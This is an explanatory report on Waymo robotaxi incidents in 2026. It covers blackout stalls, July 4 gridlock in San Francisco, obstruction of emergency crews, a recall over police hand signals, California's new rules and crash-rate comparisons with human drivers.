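During the blackout, cars stood at intersections when replies to their requests were slow. According to McNamara, the software usually resolves a request itself before a reply arrives, but it evidently did not do so at dark traffic lights, since Waymo told the CPUC that cars "wait until their requests are addressed".

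Waymo can manage with about 70 agents worldwide because its cars normally need help at different times. The power cut caused hundreds of cars to send agents the same request on the same evening. Waymo counted 829 cars that drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Even if every agent on duty had helped only those cars, each would have had about 12 to look after.

### How a queue forms

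The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten agents are available for San Francisco, and each answers one request a minute. On a normal evening the cars send eight requests a minute, and nearly all get an immediate answer. Then the lights go out and the cars start sending 15 a minute. The agents still answer ten, so the number of waiting cars grows by five every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests sent | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
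|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 10 minutes |

The agents still work at the same speed, but by the twentieth minute 100 cars are stopped at intersections. If requests then fall back to eight a minute, the agents shorten the queue by only two cars a minute. Clearing it takes another 50 minutes, so the 20-minute surge causes delays for 70 minutes in total.

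Waymo could prevent this queue by adding five agents before the surge, or by letting the cars handle a third of the dark traffic lights without contacting an agent. The second option is cheaper and works at any hour.

On a real street the queue can get worse than this, because waiting cars block one another. An agent who answers the second car in a line can't free it until the first has moved. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests had caused longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would explain. He suggested that freeing the streets could require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. Waymo later told city officials that it had introduced a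 form of triage for operational problems, so his guess was probably at least partly right.

Smith also questioned whether a car that behaves this way qualifies as level 4, the automation grade for systems that must reach a safe state without human help. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an agent, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably level 3, the grade for systems that still depend on a human to take over.

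### How many cars stopped

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to give a number for its stalled cars at a CPUC conference on January 9, claiming confidentiality. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its cars had logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which California defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

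That number is a count of stops. Only 829 cars were in the area, and they averaged about two stops each, though some may have had none and others several. Many accounts have reported the stops as cars. Martin wrote that the outage left nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the March hearing said that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled (SFCTA).

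Waymo argued that even 1,593 overstates its effect on traffic, because the total includes cars held up by congestion, other drivers' behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. This is partly fair. Waymo's cars also made more than 7,000 crossings at dark traffic lights that day. If every stoppage had happened at a dark light, there would have been roughly one for every four or five crossings, and the true rate must have been lower.

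Still, the figure is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked the streets, which depends on where they stopped and for how long. It counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, at least 63 according to the SFCTA, although some of those cars had parked out of the way. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

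SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 mentioned more than one car. Waymo cars blocked Muni vehicles in seven cases, and one Muni vehicle was 41 minutes late. These counts are certainly too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and SFMTA's controllers mentioned other transit delays that nobody wrote down. Emergency crews also had to move some of the cars.

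### What Waymo changed after the blackout

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights so that it could respond sooner. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

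The regional warning deals with the right part of the problem because it removes most of the requests, so Waymo does not have to keep enough agents on duty to handle a rare evening surge. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars could have avoided the December jams if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check.

The change removes a safeguard, because a car that misjudges a dark intersection will now cross it without an agent checking the decision. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests the risk is small, although agents had confirmed an unknown share of them.

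The fix also applies only to dark traffic lights in a known blackout. An earthquake or a burst water main would raise other questions, and many cars could again send them to agents at once. Smith pointed to a harder case, in which a disaster takes down the wireless network and the cars can't reach an agent at all. A car that had received the blackout notice before the network failed could presumably still cross dark intersections, but it would have no help with anything else.

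### July 4, 2026

San Francisco held its 2026 Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, in the city's northwestern corner. The city told people who usually watch from the Embarcadero, on the downtown waterfront, to go to viewing areas in the northwest instead, and more than 100,000 people came.

According to Martin's report in The Star, Waymo had prepared for the evening by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreeing to restrict where riders could hail its cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones.

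Reports of stalled Waymo cars nevertheless reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 p.m. Several had run out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get to them through the traffic, and clearing them took two hours.

After the show the jam got worse. Dozens of Waymo cars stood in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 got stuck in what KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) describes as the only parking area for the show, and blocked it for hours. Some drivers spent more than three hours behind Waymo cars. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that one man wrote on social media that he had been trapped for over four hours. Other drivers got out and shouted at the empty cars.

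A stopped electric car still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If they draw an assumed 3 kilowatts, a Jaguar with a tenth of its roughly 85 kilowatt-hours left will run out in less than three hours. Waymo can usually send a car to charge well before then. On July 4, the cars that needed to charge were stuck in the traffic jam, and a car with a flat battery then made the jam harder to clear. Waymo could have reduced this risk by sending only well-charged cars into the area. It has not said how much charge the cars there had.

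### Two cars that drove over fireworks

The same night, two Waymo cars in other parts of the city drove over lit fireworks. Rose Peterson and her fiancée were in one of them, on what should have been a five-minute ride to their hotel. Their car had stopped at an intersection in North Beach when a man ran into the road, set down a firework and lit it. The car then drove over the firework, which exploded underneath.

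Peterson told Martin that the car smelled as if it were on fire. The car kept driving until it stalled at another intersection, where the couple got out and walked. A second video shows the car knocking over the firework, which then shot at cars, homes and people on the pavement, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Waymo said nobody was hurt and the car was undamaged.

The other car was empty. It drove into a firework on Connecticut Street in Potrero, several miles from the bridge, and caught fire.

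Individual cars made these mistakes, which had little to do with the traffic jam. Waymo hasn't explained them. The software may have classed the firework as small debris that a car can safely drive over, which would be correct for a cardboard tube that isn't burning. A human driver who had watched the man light it would have waited. The situation was also foreseeable, since, as Underscore SF points out, people in San Francisco set off illegal fireworks in the streets every July 4.

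### How much of the jam was Waymo's doing

Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and "unplanned road closures" near the fireworks, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Karp accepted that the cars had "contributed to congestion" in the Presidio.

The explanation about closures is only partly convincing. Underscore SF cites reporting by SFGate that the city had announced many of the closures weeks in advance. Both accounts may be true, because police often close more streets than planned when a crowd outgrows its space. But a company that serves large events has to expect that. Although Waymo can keep its cars out of an area altogether, it chose instead to limit where people could hail them.

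Good evidence suggests the jam would have been bad even without Waymo cars. SFMTA apologised, and its streets director, Viktoriya Wise, admitted that the transport system "simply could not handle the volume of people". The site has fewer bus and rail connections than downtown. The city had planned bus lanes on Chestnut Street but did not put them in place, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*, and people saw no one directing traffic. An opinion piece in Streetsblog SF (2026) put most of the blame on poor transit. It described shuttles turning riders away and people walking miles to a train station after the last train had gone.

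Stella Lochman was caught in traffic away from the stalled cars. She boarded a bus home near Fort Mason, east of the Presidio, after 11 p.m., and 45 minutes later it had moved less than a block. She blamed the lack of traffic control and drivers who broke the rules to get ahead.

More people also drove to the event than the city had expected. If even a fifth of the crowd came by car, with three people in each, there were more than 6,000 cars, and a few dozen Waymos would have been about 1% of them.

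Waymo's cars probably caused a much larger share of the delay than that, because one stopped car in a single lane holds up everyone behind it. A human driver stuck in a jam can also mount a kerb, turn round or take directions from a stranger. Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo cars had struggled even before the fireworks began and had ended up "blocking key streets" and trapping Muni shuttles behind them, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a letter in which Uber also blamed Waymo for several key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo in San Francisco and has an obvious interest in blaming it.

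The city's choice of site and its weak traffic plan probably caused most of the delay across northern San Francisco, and Waymo probably caused a good part of the worst delays, in and around the Presidio. Waymo's clearest failure was the cars that stalled before the show, because traffic was still building then. Responsibility can't be divided more exactly because Waymo declined to tell KQED how many of its cars had problems or needed staff to move them.

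Waymo's cars may also have had fewer routes available than usual, because the company had not yet resumed freeway rides for the public. Cars with passengers would have had to stay on the crowded surface streets.

In its defence, Waymo said it had successfully served other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those events are a limited comparison, because stadium crowds gather in places with established traffic plans. On July 4 the city was using an unfamiliar site for a crowd larger than it had expected.

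### What California asked of Waymo

After the blackout, San Francisco asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test the plans with city agencies and update them as the fleets grow. The city also wanted data on the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address.

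Before approving Waymo's larger California territory, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked the company on May 1, 2026, for details of how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later with a description of its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The staff approved the expansion on August 14 in the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

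San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout as a sign that stopped Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest and left road safety to the DMV.

Waymo submitted its answers seven weeks before the July 4 fireworks, so they could not include anything it learned that night. Lurie wanted a stricter arrangement, in which companies prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic before deploying them.

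### Empty cars in Atlanta's cul-de-sacs

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive in northwest Atlanta complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, circling the cul-de-sac and leaving. Parents on the street were worried about the cars, which had first appeared within the previous couple of weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026).

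The empty Waymo cars came to the Atlanta cul-de-sac mostly in the early morning. One neighbour told WSB-TV, the local station that broke the story, that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 a.m. the day before. The same car may have passed more than once. Another resident said it happened on "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area". *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (Bernabe, 2026) describes footage of several cars driving down the street, round the end and back.

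All of this can happen without a fault in how the cars drive, because two other pieces of software decide where an empty car goes. Dispatch gives it a destination, such as a rider, a depot or a place to wait where demand is likely, and routing chooses the streets. The driving software follows the route, and it seems to have done so competently on Battleview Drive. Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood* attributed the gatherings to an apparent "routing behavior issue".

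Dispatch could cause such a procession by sending cars to wait on a quiet street without counting those it has already sent there. Routing could cause one by using the cul-de-sac to turn cars around. Suppose that turning there takes 90 seconds and the next best way takes 100 (again, invented numbers). Every car makes the same calculation from the same map, so they all use the cul-de-sac, and the residents get all the traffic to save each car ten seconds. Navigation apps have sent human drivers down residential streets for the same reason, but people vary their routes more and rarely drive for an hour without a destination.

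Riders in Atlanta book Waymo cars through Uber's app, so how the two companies' systems exchange ride requests may also have played a part. Waymo had to explain the causes of the school bus and flood failures to NHTSA, but not the cause of the circling, because cars that circle a street lawfully are not a safety defect. The circling burdens neighbours and adds to the miles Waymo's cars drive empty.

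The easiest fix is to mark the street on the map as closed to empty cars, much as Waymo keeps its cars away from a parade. That alone could just move the cars to the next cul-de-sac. A more lasting fix would be for the routing software to lower a street's priority each time a car uses it, so that the cars spread out.

Over the July 4 weekend, drivers in Atlanta filmed themselves stuck behind three Waymos that had frozen at an intersection. Rerouting empty cars would not prevent cars from stopping together in traffic. Solving that problem requires either better driving software or a quick response from an agent.

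## Cars that got in the way of police and firefighters

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison told every developer of driverless cars in a letter that NHTSA (2026) had found a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or had not reacted to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

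Morrison named no company, city or incident, and gave no count beyond "multiple instances". Axios (2026) reported that there was "no mistaking" that he meant Waymo. He probably did, since Waymo has by far the most robotaxis. In Texas, for example, it had 577 to Tesla's 42, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

He called the problem a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term when nothing in a system has broken but its design can't handle a situation on the road. He also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme edge cases.

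Waymo's own figures support him on that point. A spokesperson replied to the letter that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California, according to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*. Waymo drove about 2.6 million miles a week in the state that summer, so its cars had an encounter about every 50 miles. Most were presumably simple, such as an ambulance passing in the next lane. But if even one in 10,000 went badly, California would have about five bad encounters a week.

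Morrison's letter asked developers to meet by the end of July to present their solutions. It set no deadline for the fixes themselves, although The Next Web wrote in August that NHTSA had demanded them by the end of July and that the deadline had passed. Morrison threatened no specific penalties, but he warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against companies that failed to address significant safety problems. NHTSA said in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on national performance standards for automated driving, but until those exist, its main tool is the recall.

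### What the cities told NHTSA

Some of the evidence behind the letter probably came from a private meeting in the spring, where officials from San Francisco and Austin described their experience to NHTSA. WIRED reported on the meeting in April under the headline *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

San Francisco officials said they were seeing "backsliding" after earlier improvements, according to a summary by AI Directory. The head of the city's fire department said Waymo cars now frequently blocked the exits of fire stations. Officials from San Francisco and Austin complained of cars "freezing" during incidents. An Austin police leader said the cars often did not respond to officers' hand signals, although Waymo had told first responders that they would.

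These impressions come from people who deal with the failures and don't see the trips that go well. The fleet had also grown, so they could have seen more blocked exits even if each car had improved. But the complaint about hand signals was about something the cars could not reliably do, and Waymo recalled its software over a related fault seven months later.

The Police Executive Research Forum, a research group for police leaders, interviewed officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reported that driverless cars struggled with irregular street closures and did not always respond properly to officers directing traffic.

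### What TechCrunch and CNN found

TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to drive a Waymo during an emergency, including a mass shooting in Austin and a wildfire in California, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026). Its reporters used public records, body camera footage and interviews.

Six is a minimum, because reporters can find such a case only if someone recorded it and the agency released the record. The count also leaves out cars that blocked a crew and then drove off, and cars that an ambulance went around. It can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but it shows that Waymo sometimes relies on public employees for work that it has its own roadside crews to do.

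CNN published a much broader investigation in early June. It documented hundreds of incidents using government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). The total also includes incidents involving construction zones, floods and failures to yield to pedestrians, so the number involving emergency crews is smaller. Many of the incidents are allegations, and people tend to post videos only when a car does something strange.

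Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely true, but it doesn't address the cities' complaint, because a blocked ambulance delays help for a patient no matter how many other rides go well.

### An ambulance in Austin

In early March 2026, a shooting in downtown Austin killed three people and injured at least 14. CarPro reports that a Waymo car near the scene got stuck while trying to make a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims.

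A Waymo car blocked an ambulance for two minutes, according to WIRED's report. An officer contacted Waymo, switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a nearby parking garage. Disengaging the system and moving the car took him nearly a minute, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

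The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. That was partly luck, since a narrower street might have offered no other route. The effect on the police is clearer, because one officer had to spend time moving a stuck taxi during a mass shooting.

More than one Waymo may have blocked first responders during the shooting. Maxwell links to a Spectrum News report in which officials said there were five.

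Trying to turn round was reasonable, because the car was heading somewhere it should not have been. But a car blocks the most road halfway through a U-turn. The Jaguar model that Waymo mostly uses takes up about two metres of a street's width when it points along the road and nearly five when it stands across it. If another vehicle or a crowd fills the space the car needs to finish the turn, the software will stop it there to avoid a collision. Waymo has not said whether this happened in Austin.

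### A standoff in Atlanta and a fire in California

On February 17, a Waymo car with a passenger aboard drove into an active police standoff in Atlanta. It passed several marked police vehicles and stopped in the middle of the crime scene, according to Rallies' *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*. An officer disengaged it by hand, and Waymo's roadside crew collected it later. The car endangered its passenger and the officers, who had to deal with the car and passenger during the standoff.

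The Atlanta car failed earlier than the one in Austin. It seems to have treated the gaps between the police cars as open road, much as other Waymos later drove between the cones on a Bay Area freeway. A human driver would have understood that several police cars parked across a street mean the street is closed, even if there is room to pass.

In the third case, a Waymo's software couldn't follow other drivers when the highway patrol turned traffic around in Redwood City, south of San Francisco, apparently because of the wildfire on TechCrunch's list. A Waymo employee called 911 and said, "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The employee asked for officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger, according to a recording that TechCrunch obtained and *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes.

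Waymo hasn't said why the car could not turn. Possibly it was because leaving meant driving the wrong way along a lane, which the software is normally right to refuse. Remote staff couldn't override it because they only advise the car. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* acknowledges that this could look like a one-off, but its reporters found five more cases in which crews had to take the wheel.

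Police move the cars because officers are already at the scene. Waymo relies on its own roadside crews to retrieve cars that can't continue driving on their own (Waymo, 2024). During the Atlanta flood in May, the estimated wait for a crew was 54 minutes, longer than an officer who needs the street clear will wait.

### Why emergency scenes are hard for the software

When a driving system cannot determine what to do, it usually stops, and this is usually a good fallback. It fails at an emergency scene because the street has to be clear. A car that stops in front of a fire station avoids a collision but blocks the fire engine from leaving.

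An emergency scene isn't on the car's map, and the scene changes by the minute. Crews park across lanes, lay hoses, light flares and string up tape. Several of these objects are hard to detect. Police tape is about three inches wide. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart (an assumed figure, since Waymo doesn't publish its own), they are about four inches apart at 100 feet, so a level strip of tape can fall between them. A fire hose lies flat and may look like harmless debris, but driving over it can damage it or interrupt the water supply. Smoke can hide the road from the cameras and scatter the lidar's light.

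Even a car that detected every object perfectly would still have to work out what the objects mean. A row of flares can close a lane or only mark a hazard beside it, depending on where the crew put them. Human drivers usually work this out from the whole scene and from what other drivers are doing.

Hand signals are also difficult because they override lights and signs. The software normally treats a red light as a firm rule, but it has to break that rule at once when an officer waves the car through. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A prankster can send the car into cross traffic if it obeys anyone who waves, but a car that obeys only people in police uniform will ignore a road worker, or a bystander who is keeping cars away from a crash before the police arrive.

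Hogan argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. His example is the traffic break on Interstate 280. He had never seen one before he moved to California, but when a patrol car began weaving in front of him with its lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind it.

### The officer who disappeared from view

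One of the two recalls Waymo filed on November 19, 2026 concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from the car. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to wait, then set off again when it could no longer detect the officer.

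Software could make this mistake if it ties an instruction too closely to what the sensors detect at that moment:

1. The car detects an officer with a raised hand and stops, although its traffic light is green.
2. A bus passes between the car and the officer.
3. The software no longer detects a raised hand, so it goes back to following the light.
4. The light is still green, and the car enters the intersection while cross traffic is moving on the officer's signal.

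A 40-foot bus moving at 11 mph hides a person behind it for about two and a half seconds. In that time, a car accelerating gently from a stop covers roughly 15 feet, which can put its front well into the intersection. These numbers are only illustrative, because Waymo has not published a reconstruction of the collision.

The obvious fix is for the car to remember an officer's instruction when it loses sight of the officer. Driving software commonly does this for positions, so it keeps track of a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. Instructions are harder because they expire. If the officer leaves while a truck blocks the car's view, a Waymo that waits for a new signal will sit at a green light until someone intervenes.

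When a car's view of an officer is blocked, it could sensibly keep following the officer's last instruction, then look for evidence that the officer has left, such as other traffic following the lights again. If it still couldn't tell, it could ask a remote agent. That works for one car at one intersection, although an agent gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

Waymo has not described its repair in that much detail. It said the update makes the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections. As it had with school buses, Waymo made the repair before filing the recall, finishing the installation on November 6 and filing 13 days later. The recall covers all 4,488 cars.

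More importantly, in both faults the car recognised the situation and stopped correctly, but then left before it was allowed to.

Wilkins reports that a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology. That description is partly fair for the hand-signal recall, because Waymo found a specific fault and fixed it in software. But the update only improves a car's memory of an officer's signal. It won't help a car that never understood the signal, and Austin's police had complained of cars that did not respond to signals at all.

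### What California's AB 1777 changed

Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them during a drink-driving operation. They could not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", the department wrote in a post quoted by the AP. The car had no driver, and American traffic law generally punishes the driver for a violation.

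California had already passed a law in 2024 to close that gap. The law, Assembly Bill 1777, took effect on July 1, 2026, along with new DMV rules. It gives police and firefighters three tools.

| Tool | What the company must do | Likely effect at a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Answer within 30 seconds | Crews get help sooner, but someone still has to move the car |
| Electronic order to clear or avoid an area | Direct its cars out of the area, or away from it, within two minutes | Keeps more cars from arriving; does little for one that is already stuck |
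| Notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance | Respond within 72 hours | None at the time; gives the DMV a record of violations |

During the December power cut, a member of San Francisco's emergency staff who called Waymo spent nearly an hour on hold, according to testimony reported by Futurism. The phone rule's 30-second limit would have greatly shortened that wait. It would have helped little in Austin, even if California's rules applied there, because police reached Waymo quickly.

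An order to clear an area is more useful in long emergencies, such as a wildfire or a standoff. In the first minutes of a shooting, nobody may have time to draw a boundary and send it to the company. Once someone does, the company has two minutes to direct its cars, and the cars need time to drive away. Traffic can delay them, and the order could make a jam worse if it sends dozens of cars out through the same streets.

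The notices work even more slowly, because their purpose is to build a record the DMV can act on. Morrison pointed out in his letter that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. Waymo instead risks losing its permit. That penalty is far larger, but the DMV is unlikely to impose it over one blocked ambulance, so a company could receive many notices before anything happened. Los Angeles officials want a penalty short of losing the permit, and CNN reported that they backed a bill to penalise robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

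The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued. The July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, three days after the rules took effect, would have been an early test of the electronic orders, but press accounts don't mention the city sending one. The DMV based its strongest action so far, the freeway ban in November, on cars entering work zones, and did not mention notices in its public explanation.

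None of this applies outside California. Texas also regulates the cars at the state level, so Austin's police and firefighters can only ask Waymo for changes. Arizona legislators proposed requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed.

### Calls about sleeping passengers

Waymo's cars also take up emergency crews' time even when they drive correctly. If a passenger does not get out at the end of a ride and does not answer the remote staff, Waymo may call 911. Unlike a taxi, the car has no driver who can wake a sleeping passenger.

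Austin dispatchers treat a 911 call about an unresponsive robotaxi passenger as a possible heart attack if the remote agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026). Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital. An official named Patterson told the city council in April that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and tied up crews who might be needed elsewhere. Police in San Francisco had similar experiences and sometimes found drunk riders asleep in the back seat.

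Waymo can't stop making these calls, because 3% of the passengers involved needed to go to hospital. It could make fewer by trying harder to wake people first, or by sending its own staff when the cabin camera shows a passenger breathing normally. Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half, though it did not say how.

### Training the crews

Waymo has responded to first responders mainly by teaching them about its cars. It publishes guides for emergency crews and has trained more than 8,500 people in person at over 75 agencies, according to an undated page on its website. By March 2026 the total had reached 30,000, according to The Machine Herald. In December 2025 Waymo also launched an online course for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety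 offices (GHSA, 2025).

An officer trained to disengage the car will clear a street faster, but even with Waymo's help, the officer in Austin needed nearly a minute. PERF also found that each company has its own vehicles and procedures, so a crew that has learned to move a Waymo may have to learn a different procedure for a Tesla or a Zoox.

San Francisco's emergency management department told city supervisors that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which it did not consider tenable, according to Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. More training makes crews better at this work but does not reduce the amount of it.

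Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina told WIRED that feedback from first responders has been "instrumental" in improving the service. The November update may be an example, since it addressed a weakness that Austin police had described to NHTSA months earlier. But Waymo has traced the recall to a collision and has not said whether the police complaints were also a factor.

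## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo often answers criticism of a particular failure by pointing to its crash record, as it did over the school buses. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million rider-only miles up to the end of June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

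| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
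| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts include all crashes, regardless of fault. For the first three rows, they are calculated from the percentage and number of crashes avoided that Waymo reports. Waymo plots its confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are plausible given chance, as error bars on charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, with the human figure taken as exact, so they account for random variation but not for error in the human figure.

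The miles come from five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The comparison excludes newer markets such as Miami and Houston.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated cars, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. For injury crashes, the calculation is short:

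Waymo's rate = 183 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 per million miles

Human benchmark = 3.77 per million miles

Reduction = 1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) = 82%

Nearly all the difficulty is in the 3.77.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles and their miles count toward the human total, but when a human driver hits a Waymo, only one vehicle belongs to Waymo's fleet. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing Waymo's rate with the human rate of crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, therefore makes its cars look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

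Waymo also corrects the human injury-crash benchmark for unreported crashes, dividing the police figure by 0.68 because NHTSA research estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that the cars are probably safer still because so many human crashes go unreported, but for the 82% injury figure, that counts the same correction twice.

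The last big adjustment is for location. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small patch of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo splits its miles evenly between the two, the right comparison is 4.0. A Waymo rate of 1.0 would then be a 75% reduction instead of 64%. (These numbers are invented.)

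Waymo can't yet do the same for time of day, because the official mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison, since crash rates are generally higher late at night and robotaxis operate late. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two new Waymo studies on time and location, both accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention.

The comparison covers only surface streets, for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

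### What outside researchers found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' reports one by one and removed the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They kept a crash if "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police had the car carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name.

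The study reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024, many of them duplicates, to 736 actual crashes involving several companies' cars. Of these, 159 met the study's test, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes, the reduction is 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

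The method depends on judging which crashes were reportable. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as reportable, which biased the comparison against Waymo. They also checked their choices against the reports and found that police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they rejected.

The two analyses differ sharply on San Francisco. Waymo's injury reduction there is 90%, larger than in Phoenix, Los Angeles or Austin, but the IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautioned that the low figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and the injury rates support that. More than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that minor crashes in San Francisco rarely reach the records. For injury crashes alone, the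 IIHS reduction in San Francisco is 76%.

That still leaves a large gap between the human injury rates the two groups used:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, Waymo | Waymo's benchmark without the reporting correction | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
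| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

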